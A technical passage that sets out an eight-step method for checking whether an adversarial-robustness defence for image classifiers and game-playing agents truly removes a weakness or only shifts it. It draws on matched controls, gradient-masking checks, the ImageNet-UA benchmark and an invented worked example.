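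## How to test whether a robustness gain is real

Many studies of moved weaknesses also lack the comparison that is missing for Opus 5. A developer who can train a system twice, with and without the adversarial part, can find out whether a defence removed a weakness or moved it. The test has eight steps, each of which rules out a particular mistake.

### A matched control and a fixed list of changes

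Step 1 is to train an undefended control with the same architecture, learning algorithm, data and amount of training as the defended system. Without a control, it is unclear whether the defence created a weakness or the weakness would have been there anyway.

One network of each kind is not enough, because networks trained the same way can score differently. Suppose scores on a brightened screen have a standard deviation of 15 points across networks trained the same way, and the defended agent scores 45 points below the control. With one network of each kind, the standard error of that difference is 15 × √2, or about 21 points, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. With five of each, the standard error is 15 × √(2/5), or about 9.5 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Playing more games with the same two networks would not help, because it does not measure how much networks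 trained the same way differ.

Step 2 is to choose the held-out perturbation families before testing the defended system. A researcher who keeps trying new changes until one hurts the defended agent more than the control will eventually find one, even if the agents are equally robust. In fifteen independent comparisons with no real difference, there is a 29% chance that the defended agent falls two or more standard errors behind in at least one. An apparent shift in weaknesses therefore needs a second test on newly trained networks. If the developer uses the held-out families to train or tune the defence, the test will overstate how well the defence copes with unfamiliar changes.

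### Sizes and clean scores

Step 3 is to vary the size of each perturbation from harmless to ruinous. In Korkmaz's table of six screen changes, most agents lost nearly all their points, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Scores that never change are just as uninformative. In their *RoAd-RL* benchmark, Mohan and colleagues ran three attacks on one motorway agent, each with six filters and with no filter. All 21 results were exactly 1.000, meaning no loss. The agent may be robust, but an agent that took the same action whatever it saw would get the same results.

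Evaluators need to choose attack sizes separately for each family, because two degrees of rotation and two grey levels of brightness are not comparable. Kang and colleagues add that attacks may gain strength with size at different rates, so they draw only conclusions that do not depend on those rates.

Step 4 is to correct for lower clean performance, so that an agent that plays worse without an attack does not look more fragile. The share of its score that an agent keeps under attack, which is one minus Korkmaz's impact, makes this correction, but dividing the score by a fixed number does not. In one of the two groups of tasks in *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues average an agent's score over the attack sizes and divide by 1,000. Without an attack, one of their agents averaged 943 points and another averaged 859. Their robustness scores would be 0.94 and 0.86 even if neither agent lost any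 points under attack.

Even the share of its score that an agent keeps can mislead if weaker players tend to lose a larger share under any change. To check this, the developer can stop training an undefended agent once it reaches the defended agent's clean score. If both agents lose about the same share, the defended agent's weaker play is enough to explain its loss.

### Checking that the attack works

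Step 5 is to check for gradient masking, which can make a surviving weakness look as if it has gone. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack that takes many steps.
- An attack that does not use the network's gradients does more damage than one that does.
- An attack with no limit on its size still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
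- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

In each case, an attack with more information, more steps or a larger budget does no better than one with less, so it has probably got stuck.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences they broke, shows how this happens. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A change from 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the code the same, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. The defence's developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of about 8 grey levels. But attacks generated on a different network with ordinary adversarial training lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%. Attacks that use the defended network's own gradients should be at least as effective as attacks that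 don't.

Athalye and colleagues then used the real encoding to compute the network's answers and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, while a network adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had made the network less robust because the developers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding weakened.

Testing a defence that adds randomness requires a different attack. The randomness makes each gradient noisy, so the attacker averages many of them. Averaging 25 independent draws reduces the noise to a fifth of its original size.

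A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that had shown none of them. It adds random noise to a network's weights during both adversarial training and use. On 100 ImageNet classes, the noisy network had 70.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD, compared with 65.4% for an adversarially trained network without noise. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.7%, which showed that the noise had made the network slightly less robust while hiding this from ordinary PGD.

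A more direct check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) replace only the last layer of a classifier. They draw random points around a clean picture, some well inside the attack budget and others exactly at its edge, and train the new layer to separate the two groups. Every point at the edge is now an adversarial example, because the new classifier labels it differently from the clean picture.

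After planting a weakness in the defended model, researchers run the attack that the defence's developers used. If the attack often fails to find an adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Researchers also try random guessing to see how hard the planted weakness is to find. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test, and stronger attacks broke all eleven defences. A typical Q-network also ends in a linear layer, so researchers could plant weaknesses in agents in much the same way. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) offers automatic checks for six ways a gradient attack can go wrong.

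Signs of masking are harder to interpret with agents, because the score depends on more than whether an action changed. In *RoAd-RL*, a one-step attack reduced an undefended moon-landing agent to 0.793 of its clean performance, but a ten-step attack reduced it only to 0.848. The result resembles masking even though there was no defence to cause it. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step was already enough to change the agent's decisions.

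Two details of the set-up could also explain this result. Each of the ten steps used a tenth of the budget, so an input reached the edge of the budget only if all ten steps pushed it the same way. Both attacks were also designed to change the agent's action, and the action to which the agent gives the lowest probability does not always lose the most points. Developers should therefore check how many actions each attack changes before they check how many points the agent loses.

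### New attackers, and the same attacks on the control

Step 6 is to train a fresh attacker against the finished system, because a system that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones, as the retrained Go programs did. Different attacks may succeed on different inputs or starting positions, so the developer should count the most damaging result from any attack on each one, as Athalye and colleagues recommend.

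The developer should report the attacker's success at several points in its training, along with the compute used, because an attacker that has stopped improving may only be stuck. An increase in the compute needed for an attack is weak evidence of robustness by itself. Athalye and colleagues point out that a system is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

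For defences that filter the input, Zhang and colleagues also report how far a filter's recovery score drops when the attack accounts for the filter instead of ignoring it. If the score fell from 60% to 15%, the drop would be 45 points, and most of the apparent protection would be unreliable.

Step 7 is to compare sensitivity maps, which can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to include in the held-out families. KMAP and RA-NLD pictures do not show how sensitive an agent is, so the developer should take the defended agent's most sensitive direction and use Korkmaz's matrix L to calculate both agents' average squared slope along it. A higher value for the defended agent, such as the rise from 1 to 4 in the earlier two-pixel example, suggests that the weakness moved. It may also reflect the scale of the agents' Q-values, so the developer should alter the input picture along that direction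 and compare how many points each agent loses.

Step 8 is to run every attack found so far on the undefended control, so that the developer doesn't mistake an old weakness for a new one. An attack may fail even on a system with the same fault, as the gift attack in Go suggested, so the developer should also train an attacker from scratch against the control, using as much computing as was used against the defended agent.

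### UAR and ImageNet-UA

Existing benchmarks provide ready-made attacks and sizes for some of these steps. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests image classifiers against attacks that they did not meet in training. For each attack A, it computes a score called UAR, for "unforeseen adversarial robustness", from the network's accuracy at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆:

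UAR(A) = 100 × [ Σ accuracy(A, εₖ) ] / [ Σ best accuracy from training against A, at εₖ ]

The denominator is the summed accuracy of specialist networks trained against A itself, so failing where even the specialists fail does not lower a network's score. For ℓ∞ attacks on 100 ImageNet classes, the specialists' accuracy falls from 84.6% at the smallest attack size to 12.9% at the largest, and their accuracies at the six sizes add up to 362.8. A network whose accuracies add up to half as much, 181.4, has a UAR of 50.

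As in the earlier transfer study, the smallest size barely affects a specialist's accuracy, and the largest brings it below 25% or confuses people. The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR for ℓ1 changes, elastic deformation, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise.

| Training (ℓ∞ budgets in grey levels) | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
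| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that strong ℓ∞ training improves robustness to ℓ∞ attacks at the expense of robustness to others. Correcting for clean accuracy weakens part of this claim. When the training budget rises from 4 to 16 grey levels, mUAR and clean accuracy both fall by 11%. The evidence of a loss is stronger at 32 grey levels, where mUAR is 25% lower than at 4 and clean accuracy is only 16% lower. But mUAR is still more than twice the undefended network's, so the average does not show that training moved the weaknesses.

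An average score can still hide a weakness. Kang and colleagues report that ℓ2 training raised mUAR, the average across attacks, from 14.0 to 50.7. Scores improved substantially against every attack except fog, which had also exposed weaknesses in defended classifiers in earlier tests.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the paper. The new version has nineteen attacks. Eight count towards the score, and the other eleven are available for tuning defences. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks, usually at a medium size. It no longer compares networks with specialists or averages over sizes, so anyone checking whether weaknesses have moved should also use the benchmark's low and high settings.

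Some of its results show why the choice of size and control matters. An undefended ResNet-50 scores 1.6%, and at most 6.3% on any single attack, so a defence has almost no accuracy to take away. The same network scores 10.0% after ℓ∞ training and 13.9% after ℓ2 training. These gains are real, but this comparison could hardly have shown a weakness moving from one attack to another.

A defence has more room to lower accuracy when the undefended network is stronger. A large undefended network, ConvNeXt-V2, averages 19.2% accuracy across eight attacks, and a smaller ConvNeXt with ℓ∞ training averages 22.3%. The defended network still does worse on five of the eight attacks. Under elastic deformation, for example, its accuracy is 23.8%, compared with 39.1% for the undefended one. The higher average may hide weaknesses that the training moved from some attacks to others, but the networks also differ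 in size, design and pretraining. An undefended ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters is more similar to the defended one and averages only 9.7%. Without its scores on each attack, we can't tell which of the five losses the defence caused.

Later benchmarks have extended the approach. MultiRobustBench reports the worst attack as well as the average, and for agents, *RoAd-RL* and *ARB4WM* summarise performance over a range of attack sizes. The 2025 bandit study trained on attacks with the same names as some in ImageNet-UA, such as Wood and Gabor. Once a developer trains on an attack, that attack no longer tests how well a defence handles unforeseen attacks.

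### A worked example

The scores below are invented. A developer has trained five undefended agents, with an average clean score of 100, and five defended agents, with an average of 80. The minimum score is 0. Each cell gives the undefended score, then the defended score, then, in brackets, the change in the share of the clean score kept, from undefended to defended agents. For example, under a medium change in brightness, the undefended agents keep 90/100, or 90%, and the defended agents keep 36/80, or 45%, so the change is −45 points. Differences of less than about 20 points could be chance.

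| Invented example | Small | Medium | Large | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight changes to all pixels (trained-against) | 40 → 76 (+55) | 10 → 72 (+80) | 0 → 48 (+60) | Partial removal |
| Big changes to a few pixels, gradient attack | 70 → 76 (+25) | 40 → 68 (+45) | 10 → 56 (+60) | See next row |
| Big changes to a few pixels, gradient-free attack | 70 → 56 (0) | 40 → 32 (0) | 10 → 8 (0) | Masking |
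| Brightness | 98 → 76 (−3) | 90 → 36 (−45) | 30 → 4 (−25) | Relocation |
| Rotation | 80 → 64 (0) | 40 → 32 (0) | 5 → 4 (0) | Coverage gap |
| Blur | 90 → 76 (+5) | 50 → 72 (+40) | 15 → 56 (+55) | Partial removal |

If a fresh attacker does no better than PGD when using the changes the agents trained against, the gain on those changes is real, though the agents still lose 40% of their score at the largest size. The gain under blur suggests that some of the protection carries over to a change the agents never trained on.

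The defended agents also seem to resist big changes to a few pixels when the attack uses gradients, but this apparent gain disappears at all three sizes under a gradient-free attack. The gradient-free attack does no more damage to the undefended agents than the gradient attack did, so the gradient attack missed a weakness only in the defended agents.

Under rotation, defended and undefended agents keep exactly the same share of their clean scores, so the training left an existing weakness unchanged. The defended agents' raw scores under rotation are lower at every size, by as much as 16 points, because their clean scores are lower too. A developer who compared only raw scores might wrongly conclude that the defence had made rotation more harmful.

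Brightness is the only family where the defence did harm. The harm is clearest at the medium size. At the small size neither kind of agent loses much, and beyond the large size both would soon score zero. If the result holds up in a second set of trained networks, the overall verdict is that the defence moved the agent's weaknesses, though it also removed some.

Only the separate rows show this, because the average and the worst result both improve. The average over the five families and three sizes rises from 44.5 to 54.4 with the scores from the gradient attacks, and from 44.5% to 59.3% when the masked scores are replaced and results are measured as the share kept. At the medium size, the most damaging family leaves the undefended agents with 10 points and the defended ones with 32. An attacker who could choose any of these changes would do less harm to the defended agents, but a user whose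 screen is too bright would be much worse off with a defended agent.

### Realistic threats or many threats

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the agent will encounter. One school of thought judges a defence by its threat model, the limits it assumes on an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a robustness claim without a threat model is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can always win. An attack outside a defence's stated limits may teach researchers something useful, but it does not refute the developer's claim.

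Developers can also use a realistic threat model to decide which results matter. A broad average includes results that don't, so it penalises an indoor robot for failing in snow, and adding three more kinds of weather to the benchmark could change which defence ranks first.

A robustness gain should be tested against many kinds of attack because developers seldom know which ones they will face. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. A developer who writes the threat model can also choose perturbations that the defence already handles, and a test limited to those cannot reveal that the weakness has moved elsewhere. Theory offers little help in predicting which other attacks a defence will resist. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to unforeseen attacks, notes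 that researchers poorly understand when robustness to one attack extends to others.

Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓp limits do not match real threats well. They defend studying these limits partly because a system that fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues' results complicate this argument a little. The large ConvNeXt-V2 had 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 4 grey levels, yet its UA2 score was nearly twice that of the ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ training. Even so, it was hardly robust to the unforeseen attacks, misclassifying about four pictures in five.

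A test needs to include many families of changes and search for the worst case within each one, because random changes can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

The two approaches mostly serve different purposes. A threat model is the right standard for judging whether a defence does what its developer promised. Comparing the trained agent with an undefended control across a broad range of perturbations shows whether the training caused harm elsewhere. This comparison does not need to cover every possible perturbation. If the agent has become less sensitive to the changes it was trained against, one confirmed increase in sensitivity to another change is enough to establish that the weakness has moved.

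A test can show that a weakness was removed only for the attack families and perturbation sizes it includes, and nobody can list every family. A robustness certificate likewise covers only a specified set of perturbations.

Moving a weakness may be acceptable if neither attackers nor ordinary conditions can trigger the new one. For example, greater sensitivity to brightness might be a reasonable tradeoff in a sealed factory cell with constant lighting, where attackers can tamper with the camera signal but not with the lamps. The developer should still report the new weakness, because the next customer may install the same agent beside a window, where the light changes.
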